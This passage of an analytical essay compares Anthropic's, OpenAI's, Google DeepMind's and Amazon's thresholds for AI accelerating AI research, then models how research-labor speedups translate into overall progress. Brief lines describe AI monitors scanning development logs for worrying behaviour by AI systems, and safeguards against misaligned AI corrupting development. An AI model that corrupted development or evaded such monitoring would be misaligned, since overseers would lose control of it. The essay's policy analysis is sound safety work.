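After three months, the company with the discovery seems to be accelerating more, and after six months the two look identical. But after two years, the company with the discovery is still only six months ahead of the old schedule, while the company with the doubled rate is two years ahead.

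It is hard to tell which of these happened at OpenAI in 2026. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of accumulated research and unused computing power would then have taken effect at about the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March, close to the bend in the curve, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a permanent sevenfold speedup, and less than a year of data after the bend is too little to decide between them.

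Anthropic's results could reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump, but another forum user, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. Which reading is used could determine whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at a doubling.

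A real increase in the rate of progress can also be temporary. Davidson explains that if each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much research effort as the last, progress will eventually slow even with a large workforce of AI researchers. A temporary speedup could still be dangerous, because six months of software progress at ten times the old pace would bring five years' worth of improvements.

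## Which quantity each company's threshold uses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds based on how fast AI capabilities advance overall. Each company also asks whether AI could do the research itself, which concerns labor but not speed. Only one threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, amounts to a labor speedup. The companies compare progress with different baselines, so the same acceleration could cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's.

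### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy in October 2024. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This level tests whether a model can replace a researcher, which it could do without making anything faster.

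The higher level was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which meant faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold in an average year, so two years of progress in one meant growth of about 1,000-fold. The first speed threshold Anthropic put a number on therefore measured overall progress.

Anthropic's numerical test used the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whoever had trained it, and had no condition about what caused the growth. Suppose another company built an enormous data center and trained a model with 120 times as much compute as the year before, while algorithms and post-training improved at their usual rates of 2.8-fold and threefold. Effective compute would have grown about 1,000-fold without any help from AI. Anthropic might not have counted this case, because it described the threshold as an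 ability of AI to cause the acceleration.

Version 2.1 also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it. Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

By February 2026 Anthropic was relying on more subjective evidence. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Version 3.0 has no entry-level threshold, and a model crosses the remaining research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. Under the old rule, if Anthropic could not tell whether progress had doubled, it would have had to assume that it had. Removing that requirement could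 matter as much as the choice of quantity when the evidence is as uncertain as staff surveys and short benchmark trends.

### Two readings of one sentence

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. The phrase seems to mean overall progress, but someone could also apply it to research labor, reasoning that researchers who do two years' work in one year have compressed two years of progress. That would be right if labor were the only constraint on research.

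Anthropic's employees estimated that Opus 4.6 let them do about 2.5 times as much work, and that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, these surveys would have put both models over a threshold defined as a doubling of productivity, but they could not show whether either model had doubled the overall rate of progress.

Anthropic chose overall progress in version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, 2026. The threshold became "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". A footnote distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

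Anthropic announced the new wording as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The changelog in the policy itself mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold, which seems closer to the truth. Besides resolving the ambiguity, Anthropic made three changes:

- It stopped using 2018–2024 as the baseline and used the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
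- It required that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- It added a separate way to cross the threshold, which is AI that could replace its whole research staff.

### Anthropic's current test

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. That version was apparently still current in mid-November, when Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page newer than its August risk report (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

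The July revision dealt with a case that version 3.1 handled oddly. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year. Then something like a chip shortage makes progress harder, and the index would rise by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but AI-assisted research keeps it at 10. Progress is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it meets the speed condition in version 3.1, even though the index is rising no faster than before.

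Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. In the example, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year. Anthropic reasons that if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there can be a strong argument that progress will stay steady. This is fair as long as those causes persist. If the chip shortage ended, AI's help could suddenly accelerate progress.

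"Extended" means at least three model generations. This requirement applies to the baseline, not the doubling, so progress can cross the threshold without staying twice as fast for three generations. The longer baseline prevents one unusually good release from raising the threshold for later ones.

The baseline depends partly on judgment, because the policy gives no date at which AI's contributions to research became significant. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year over one long period and by 15 points a year over a later one. If AI was already contributing significantly in the later period, that period is excluded and the threshold is 20 points a year. Otherwise, the later period is the baseline and the threshold is 30.

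Anthropic does not name a unit for "aggregate capabilities" either. Its worked example uses effective compute, but the phrase could equally refer to a benchmark index. The two measures can give different speedups for the same models.

A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before July, version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both July changes make the threshold harder to cross, and they fit its stated purpose, "to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Anthropic uses the doubling as a sign of this self-reinforcing process. It also admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into a workable form.

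The other way to cross the threshold does not involve speed. It applies if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If Anthropic paid these employees $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would be enough, even if it worked no faster than they do. Replacing the researchers with AI would not in itself speed up the work, but the company could then expand its research workforce as fast as it could get chips. This test could therefore detect a danger before capabilities began to advance faster. The doubling test covers the opposite case, where progress has already sped up a lot but a few tasks still need people.

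Anthropic can also meet the threshold based on a forecast, because the doubling only has to be one it would "observe or expect". According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a particular model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

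Crossing the threshold has weaker consequences than it once did. For the higher research level, version 2.1 required at least protection against model theft by state-level attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic only recommends similar protection for the industry as a whole. Its own plans include ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or other AI systems. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

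### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) uses a labor speedup for its lower level and a progress speedup for its higher one. A model reaches the lower level, called High, for AI self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with the same researchers in 2024.

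OpenAI states this threshold as extra people, so it is close to a parallel labor speedup. If each assistant were as useful as a researcher, the effect would be like doubling the company's staff. With the exponent of 0.7, that has the same effect as making the existing staff about 1.6 times faster. The true figure might be lower, since an engineering assistant would presumably help less with choosing what to study.

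By this rough conversion, the High level is close. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos Preview produced a serial speedup of 1.55 at Anthropic, which is almost the same number. OpenAI cannot tell from its count of agent running time whether a model has reached the High level, because that level is defined by impact.

OpenAI treats High as a milestone on the way to a more dangerous level. Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate at High, and OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security before the next level is reached. The only safeguard it specifically requires for High self-improvement is a set of security controls.

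OpenAI defines its Critical level, fully automated AI research, in two ways. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could appear before progress speeds up. The lagging indicator is a model causing a new generation's worth of improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months.

The lagging indicator is a progress speedup of five. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, and a step of that size would have to take only about four weeks. The example avoids part of the usual problem with counting generations, because the company could not reach Critical by renaming smaller steps.

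Five times the pace of 2024 is very fast. In Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 on Anthropic's index, the AECI. Gaining that much every four weeks would add about 85 points a year. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024 on Epoch AI's index, which is similar but not identical to the AECI, so the comparison is approximate.

Waiting for the lagging indicator could also mean that OpenAI responds too late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before OpenAI was satisfied that the speedup was sustained, fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate would already have happened. The leading indicator is supposed to prevent this, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI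 gives no criterion for when this adds up to a superhuman research scientist. The essay also points out that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore has to both interpret the definition and judge whether its own model meets it.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are far apart. If AI progressed three or four times as fast as in 2024, OpenAI would be well past High, but it would not have reached Critical unless it also decided that it had a superhuman researcher. Until then, its self-improvement thresholds would require only the security controls that High already requires. Anthropic's doubling threshold falls between the two levels. The same acceleration could therefore lead Anthropic to announce that it had crossed its main research threshold while OpenAI, correctly following its own rules, announced nothing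 new.

OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already had to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. A Critical finding on self-improvement might therefore lead to a short halt, or no halt if the safeguards were ready in time.

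OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* was still in use in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, so the 2025 thresholds remain the relevant ones.

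OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) includes tests for the High level of self-improvement but none for the Critical level, although it includes Critical tests for biology and cybersecurity. This suggests that OpenAI did not think fully automated research was close, but the lagging indicator would in any case appear in the pace of releases, not in a test of one model.

### Google DeepMind and Amazon

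The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has one level for speed and one for replacement. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, making AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

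The acceleration level uses overall progress, as Anthropic's doubling threshold does. The automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement test but has a stricter cost limit, since Anthropic would count AI that costs up to five times as much as its staff. If AI could automate research but was still expensive, it would meet Anthropic's test first.

Amazon's framework, from February 2025, sets its threshold for AI research at AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. AI could make progress several times faster without crossing a threshold of this kind.

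### Davidson's threshold on software progress

Davidson proposed a threshold based on software progress, which falls between research labor and overall AI progress, in Forethought's rough note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). He would treat AI as very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. For example, if the training compute needed for a given level of capability halved every twelve months in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold, falling to an eighth within a year.

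Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as research labor, but it excludes growth in training compute. Davidson has a safety reason for focusing on software progress. Companies can roughly observe how many chips their competitors have, and new chips take time to arrive, which limits how far and how suddenly one company can get ahead. Better algorithms and data are much harder for outsiders to see or control. If software alone could drive very fast progress, companies might race because they could no longer rule out that a rival was far ahead.

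Davidson expects a threefold speedup would require AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks. He also thinks progress might soon become faster still, so he recommends that companies pause development at an earlier warning sign unless they already have strong protective measures. These include security that can stop a state from stealing the model, safeguards against misaligned AI corrupting the development process, and a responsible outside organization that approves the most important decisions.

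The main warning sign is a doubling of the pace of software progress that is plausibly due to AI. A company would have to make three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in 18 months or less. The long period makes a lucky discovery less likely to set off the warning. If the company were already confident that AI was responsible, one year's worth of progress in six months would be enough, because luck would be less of a concern. If AI did not seem to be the cause, Davidson would still want at least a temporary pause while the company investigated.

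This warning could fail if progress jumped almost directly from its normal speed to three times as fast. Davidson therefore adds a test of whether AI can do research tasks by itself. A company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not greatly accelerate progress. The test would only need to rule out a large, sudden speedup, not measure it accurately. If a model did at least five, the company would pause and could then use a randomized trial and a survey to study the model's effect on a small group of employees.

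Davidson's numbers are closer to Anthropic's than they look. If compute and software normally contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, his danger threshold equals a doubling of overall progress, and his warning sign equals overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. If training compute stopped growing, software progress at three times its old speed would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, so Davidson's danger threshold would still be met but a threshold at doubled overall progress would not.

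### The thresholds compared

The table lists the three largest developers' thresholds that measure speed or replacement, along with Davidson's proposal. A dash means the threshold has no set period.

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026): doubled progress | Overall progress | The rate expected without significant AI help, and the fastest rate seen without it over at least three model generations | Two years of progress in one, observed or expected |
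| Anthropic, version 3.4: replacement of research staff | Labor, but not its speed | All of its research scientists and engineers, at up to 5 times the cost | – |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High: an assistant for every researcher | Labor speedup | The same researchers in 2024 | – |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical: superhuman research agent | Labor, but not its speed | Human research scientists | – |
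| OpenAI, version 2, Critical: a model generation in a fifth of the time | Overall progress | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025): acceleration | Overall progress | Historical rates | – |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025): automation | Labor, but not its speed | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | – |
| Davidson's proposal (March 2025): warning sign at 2 times | Software progress | 2020–2023 | Three years of progress in 18 months |
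| Davidson's proposal: danger threshold at 3 times | Software progress | 2020–2023 | – |

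## How a labor speedup converts into a progress speedup

OpenAI's High level amounts to a labor speedup of roughly 1.6, while Anthropic's main threshold is a progress speedup of 2. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how much faster AI progress becomes when research staff get more done. In public estimates, forecasters usually convert the labor speedup into a speedup of software progress, then account for the part of AI progress that comes from larger training runs. They mostly agree on these steps but not on the numbers to use. Depending on the numbers, overall progress might double once researchers are four times as productive, or not until they are forty times as productive.

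### From labor to software progress

The first step uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how much a business produces from two inputs, usually labor and capital. Here the inputs are research labor and experiment compute:

software speedup = (labor speedup)^a × (compute multiple)^(1 − a)

The compute multiple is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. The exponent a is the elasticity of progress to labor and lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0.55, 1% more labor makes software progress about 0.55% faster. The exponents on labor and compute add up to 1, so a company whose staff work twice as fast and have twice as much experiment compute makes software progress twice as fast. If the staff work twice as fast but experiment compute doesn't grow, the compute multiple stays at 1 and the software speedup is 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

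Doubling staff speed again multiplies the result by another 1.46, so a labor speedup of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt worked out this case for Redwood Research in response to Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. His best guess for the exponent is 0.55, but he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same labor speedup makes software progress only 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, and 2.6 times as fast with 0.7.

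These exponents are educated guesses. One way to estimate them is to ask researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of their compute. If they answer 2.5 times slower, the exponent on compute is about 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and the exponent on labor is 0.6. Researchers may not estimate the slowdown well, especially since they would run different experiments with less compute.

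In a Cobb-Douglas function, more labor always helps, however scarce compute is. In other formulas, compute caps progress, so extra labor eventually achieves almost nothing. Greenblatt expects the Cobb-Douglas function to hold roughly for increases of up to about thirtyfold, and is less sure beyond that.

The formula also takes a serial labor speedup as its input. Doubling the number of researchers is equivalent to a serial speedup of about 1.6, so it makes software progress only 1.3 times as fast.

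### The discount for training compute

If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, only the part of AI progress that comes from software speeds up:

overall speedup = s × software speedup + (1 − s)

Here s is the share of normal AI progress that comes from software, which Greenblatt puts at about two thirds. With a software speedup of 2.15, overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

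The formula follows from measuring progress by the logarithm of effective compute. If software normally becomes 9 times as efficient in a year while training compute triples, effective compute grows by a factor of 27, and software accounts for two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the pace of overall progress means growth by a factor of 27 × 27 = 729 in a year. Training compute still supplies a factor of 3, so software has to supply a factor of 243, or 9^2.5, which means software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

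The table shows the labor speedup a company would need, without the discount in the third column and with it in the last.

| Exponent on labor | Overall speedup from a labor speedup of 4 | Labor speedup needed to double software progress | Labor speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 10 | 21 |

A labor speedup of 4 would be enough to double overall progress at the highest exponent, but the lowest exponent would require about five times as much. The share of normal progress that software drives, s, matters less. With the exponent at 0.55, doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of 7.4 instead of 5.3 if s is one half, as Davidson guessed, and 4.4 if s is four fifths.

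Greenblatt's central numbers make different companies' thresholds comparable. If OpenAI's High level is like doubling the staff, it makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of overall progress, corresponds to a labor speedup of 5.3. Davidson's danger threshold, software progress at three times its previous speed, requires a labor speedup of 7.4. OpenAI's Critical level, five times the 2024 pace, requires about 34, which is beyond the range where Greenblatt trusts the formula. A company that hired more researchers instead of making them faster would need about 11 times as many to double the pace of overall progress.

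### Anthropic's estimate

In April 2026 Anthropic made a similar conversion in the system card for Mythos Preview. It took its staff's fourfold estimate seriously, but argued that completing individual tasks faster does not speed up research by the same factor, because researchers still need compute to test promising ideas at scale. It calculated a progress speedup below 2, using its best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output. It said that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

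Anthropic did not publish the elasticity a, but we can infer it from its other numbers. Ten times the observed uplift is about 40. If a labor speedup of 40 exactly doubles progress, then 40^a = 2, and a is about 0.19. If Anthropic also applied the discount for training compute, counting software as two thirds of progress, then 40^a = 2.5, and a is about 0.25. Both values are below the lowest elasticity that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible.

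With these elasticities, Anthropic's estimate was probably well below 2. A labor speedup of 4 would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, with or without the discount, while Greenblatt's formula gives 1.75. Both results support Anthropic's conclusion that progress had not doubled, but a speedup of 1.75 would leave much less time to prepare.

Greenblatt is very skeptical of the claim about a tenfold increase, and thinks a 40x serial labor speedup would make progress much more than twice as fast. The central version of the formula gives an overall speedup of about 5.4x, although 40x is outside the range for which Greenblatt proposed it. An exponent of 0.3 still gives about 2.35x. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic bases its decisions on a private model that is much less cautious than the public ones, and wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

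This request seems reasonable, because a safety conclusion that depends on a single elasticity is hard to assess without knowing its value, and Anthropic could publish that value without revealing any research secrets.

Anthropic and Greenblatt may agree about how much Mythos Preview sped up progress in April. Greenblatt estimates a serial labor speedup of 1.55, which makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, close to the 1.3 that Anthropic's numbers imply. But Anthropic seems to combine a larger labor speedup with a lower elasticity than Greenblatt does, so they could still disagree widely about future progress.

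### What could explain the gap

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's 4 and 40 are not serial labor speedups. They might be on the scale of its survey, where people give higher answers than a careful comparison would support. Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic's claim could be fair if it only means that progress might double by the time survey answers reach 40, but says the company should then make this clear. Anthropic describes the uplift as applying to individual tasks, which fits this reading.

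If employees were thinking of the number of extra colleagues they would need, an answer of 40 would mean a serial speedup of only 40^0.7, or about 13. The implied elasticity with the training compute discount would rise from 0.25 to about 0.35, which is inside Greenblatt's range. If employees also counted work of little value, the true speedup would be even lower and the elasticity higher.

The median answers about value in METR's 2026 survey ranged from 1.4 to 2. If a company's research staff gained that much, its overall progress would be roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Three quite different starting points therefore give similar results for the spring of 2026, although none of them tests the exponent.

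Diminishing returns could explain much of the remaining gap. By design, Greenblatt's formula describes the speed of progress at one moment and doesn't account for research getting harder as people find the easier improvements. Anthropic cites diminishing returns as one reason that doubling its headcount or its staff's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress.

In a simple growth model, a company's research effort, meaning its labor and experiment compute combined, normally doubles every year. This growth just offsets the growing difficulty of research, so software improves at a steady pace. Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight, and effort then keeps growing as before. Software progress is twice as fast at first, but the company also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so the speedup fades. Software progress averages 1.58 times its normal speed over the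 first year, 1.22 times over the second, and 1.10 times over the third. In the long run the company is one year ahead of its old schedule, because it always has the research effort it would otherwise have had a year later.

In the same model, with Greenblatt's exponent and training compute discount, a one-time labor speedup of 5.3x doubles overall progress only at the first moment. Doubling progress for a whole year requires a speedup of about 16x, and keeping the average at double speed for two years requires about 70x. Anthropic's 40x falls between these two figures, so its estimate might be defensible even for a true serial speedup if it meant lasting acceleration. Its threshold, two years of progress in one, does refer to a period.

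But a one-time jump is a poor description of AI's effect on research. If models keep improving, the labor speedup keeps rising too, which can offset the growing difficulty. A company that assumed a single jump and waited for a labor speedup of 40 could find that progress had doubled well before then. Diminishing returns help explain Anthropic's number but don't make it safe to rely on.

### The AI Futures Project's figure

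The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a detailed model from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. As Greenblatt understands the model, overall progress doubles at a serial labor speedup of about 8. That is higher than Greenblatt's own figure of 5.3 but a fifth of Anthropic's apparent 40. With Greenblatt's discount, doubling at 8 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44.

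Greenblatt describes the simple formula as a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The AI Futures version treats labor and experiment compute as slightly harder to substitute for each other than a Cobb-Douglas function does, which lowers the benefit of extra labor as labor becomes more plentiful. It also treats research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, separately from coding, so a speedup in coding alone would have a different effect from one that also improved the choice of experiments.

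In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated how quickly AI's help with coding is growing. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the software engineering speedup at 2 rather than the survey answer of 4, because employees probably overestimate it. The update measures growth in the gain, defined as the speedup minus one, so no help from AI counts as zero. In Anthropic's surveys, the gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. But the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude's coding tool, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, so Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months.

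If the gain for all research labor grew equally fast, overall progress would double in the second half of 2027 under either view of the conversion. To get from Greenblatt's 1.55 in April 2026 to the required 5.3, the gain has to rise from 0.55 to 4.3, which takes about three doublings, or 15 months. To get from 4 to 40 on Anthropic's survey, it has to rise from 3 to 39, which takes 3.7 doublings, or between 18 and 19 months.

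It would double much sooner if Anthropic's staff were right about their productivity and Greenblatt was right about the exponent. Going from 4 to 5.3 would take less than three months. The two numbers should therefore be judged together. Someone who doubts either the survey or the exponent can find the situation in April reassuring, but if both estimates are right, the threshold was very close.

Anthropic said in November, seven months after the system card, that it had met its threshold. That is earlier than either of the slower paths would suggest, but it is weak evidence about the elasticity because the statement rested partly on expected progress and the threshold allows for causes of acceleration other than AI.

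### From lines of code to progress

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to estimate the labor speedup without relying on what employees think. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. With one more step for training compute, his calculation looks like this:

1. Before AI, researchers spent about half their time coding. If AI makes them produce 8 times as much code and does not help with anything else, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents gives a serial labor speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.
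2. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, this makes software progress about 1.77 times as fast.
3. With software at two thirds of AI progress, overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast.

Kwa stops after the second step, which leaves out the discount for training compute. He therefore expects the doubling in Anthropic's threshold at a labor speedup of about 3.5, which he thought could happen within a year or so. A labor speedup of 5.3 is the better comparison because it includes the discount.

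The labor speedup depends heavily on the share of time spent coding. Kwa assumes half, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable, and warns that this figure is quite uncertain. Eight times the code would mean a labor speedup of 1.9 if the true share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

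Kwa does not find a software speedup of 1.77 reassuring. A labor speedup of 3.5 would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding, so a company could automate that much coding before meeting the threshold. Compute is also growing. Kwa calculates that if it grew eightfold in two years while the labor speedup reached 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast, with AI's help with labor accounting for only a factor of 2.

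This is right for research effort, but it probably overstates how fast capabilities would improve. Compute was growing rapidly before AI helped much with research, and progress needed that growth to keep its usual pace. The baseline already includes that growth, so only faster growth should count as an acceleration.

### Why eight times the code is a lucky number

The first step uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which treats coding and other research work as fairly easy to substitute for each other. It fixes the elasticity of substitution, the measure of how easy this is, at 1. With a lower elasticity, extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, while a higher one lets researchers make up for doing less of the other work by writing more code. Nobody knows the true value, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters when code output has grown eightfold.

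If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast coding tools would spend less of their time coding and more on the rest of their work. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would take up only 17% of their time, so AI would have to make it about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, and AI would only have to make it 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount. Each extra piece of code would also be worth more than when code is a poor substitute.

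These two effects almost cancel. Kwa derives an approximate formula for how much the estimated labor speedup U changes with the elasticity of substitution σ, when code output has grown by a factor M and coding used to take up half the time:

change in log U ≈ 0.25 × [−log M + (log M)² / 2] × (σ − 1)

The first term in the brackets reflects the smaller coding speedup that a higher elasticity implies, and the second reflects the greater value of the extra code. With natural logarithms, the terms cancel when M is about 7.4. At M = 8 they sum to 0.08, so the choice of elasticity hardly changes the result.

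At M = 45, about the third-quarter figure in Anthropic's securities filing, they come to about 3.4. This is roughly forty times as much, because the second term grows with the square of the logarithm. The table applies Kwa's full equations to both counts, then uses Greenblatt's central numbers to convert the results to overall progress.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor speedup at 8 times the code | Overall speedup | Labor speedup at 45 times the code | Overall speedup |
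|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 3.0 |

The method becomes less informative as the amount of code grows. With 8 times as much code, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast at every elasticity shown, but with 45 times as much, it could be well below or well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, depending on the elasticity.

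Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, producing 45 times the code would require AI to make coding about 550 times faster, and researchers would spend only about 4% of their time coding, which seems implausible. If they still spend about a fifth of their time coding, the elasticity is about 0.7 and the labor speedup would be about 4.9, close to what is needed to double the pace of AI progress under Greenblatt's formula.

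Kwa considers the amount of code a better starting point for estimating the labor speedup than the speed of coding. If he knew only that AI made coding eight times faster, the labor speedup could be from 2.2 to 4.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The amount of code also reflects how researchers choose to spend their time, and therefore how useful they find additional code, though this advantage depends on their choosing well.

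### Whether the code is worth as much as before

All of these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is the weakest part of the argument. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. Kwa checked this against METR's 2025 trial, in which ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives a real increase of about 4.4, which the simple formula converts to a labor speedup of 2.1.

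But wordiness probably can't explain most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the quarter after that. Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and that the newer models did not seem much wordier. He admits very fast coding might cause more bloat, since researchers would no longer have time to read what the AI wrote.

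A second problem is code that works but is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, which they would not have done by hand. A sensible person would do such work only if it were worth the time it takes with AI. If AI makes it 25 times faster, an hour with AI replaces 25 hours of hand coding, so each of those 25 hours could be worth as little as 4% of an hour of ordinary coding. A company could then produce many times more code and gain very little.

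People may also spend too much time on code because writing it with AI is fun. This would undermine Kwa's main reason for preferring code counts, since how researchers spent their time would no longer show what was most useful.

To allow for some of these differences, Kwa built another version of the model in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. In this version, producing eight times as much code gives a labor speedup of 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 if he also corrects for wordiness. Overall, he estimates that AI coding agents at Anthropic give a labor speedup of about 2.5, which would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

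Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One colleague thought the argument failed if AI code was 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it had very little value. The real increase in code would then be a bit less than threefold and the labor speedup about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview. Overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is still possible because there is little evidence for these corrections, but they are large enough that the code count does not rule out the lower estimate.

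The same corrections matter even more for the third-quarter figure. If only a fifth of the 45-fold increase was useful code of the old kind, the real increase was ninefold. This would put the labor speedup back at about 3 and overall progress at a little over 1.5 times its normal speed. Anthropic, which unlike outsiders has the code, could help settle this by comparing old and new samples, for example by removing everything unnecessary from both and counting what is left.

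## Experiment compute as the limiting input

Greenblatt's conversion sets no upper limit on how far research labor can speed up AI progress. If experiment compute does set a limit, a company could automate all of its research and still not double the pace of AI progress.

### How a ceiling arises

Economists model this possibility with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a more general version of the Cobb-Douglas function:

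software speedup = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is the labor speedup, C is the compute multiple, and a is the weight on labor. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute, whereas in Kwa's calculation it is between coding and other research work. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

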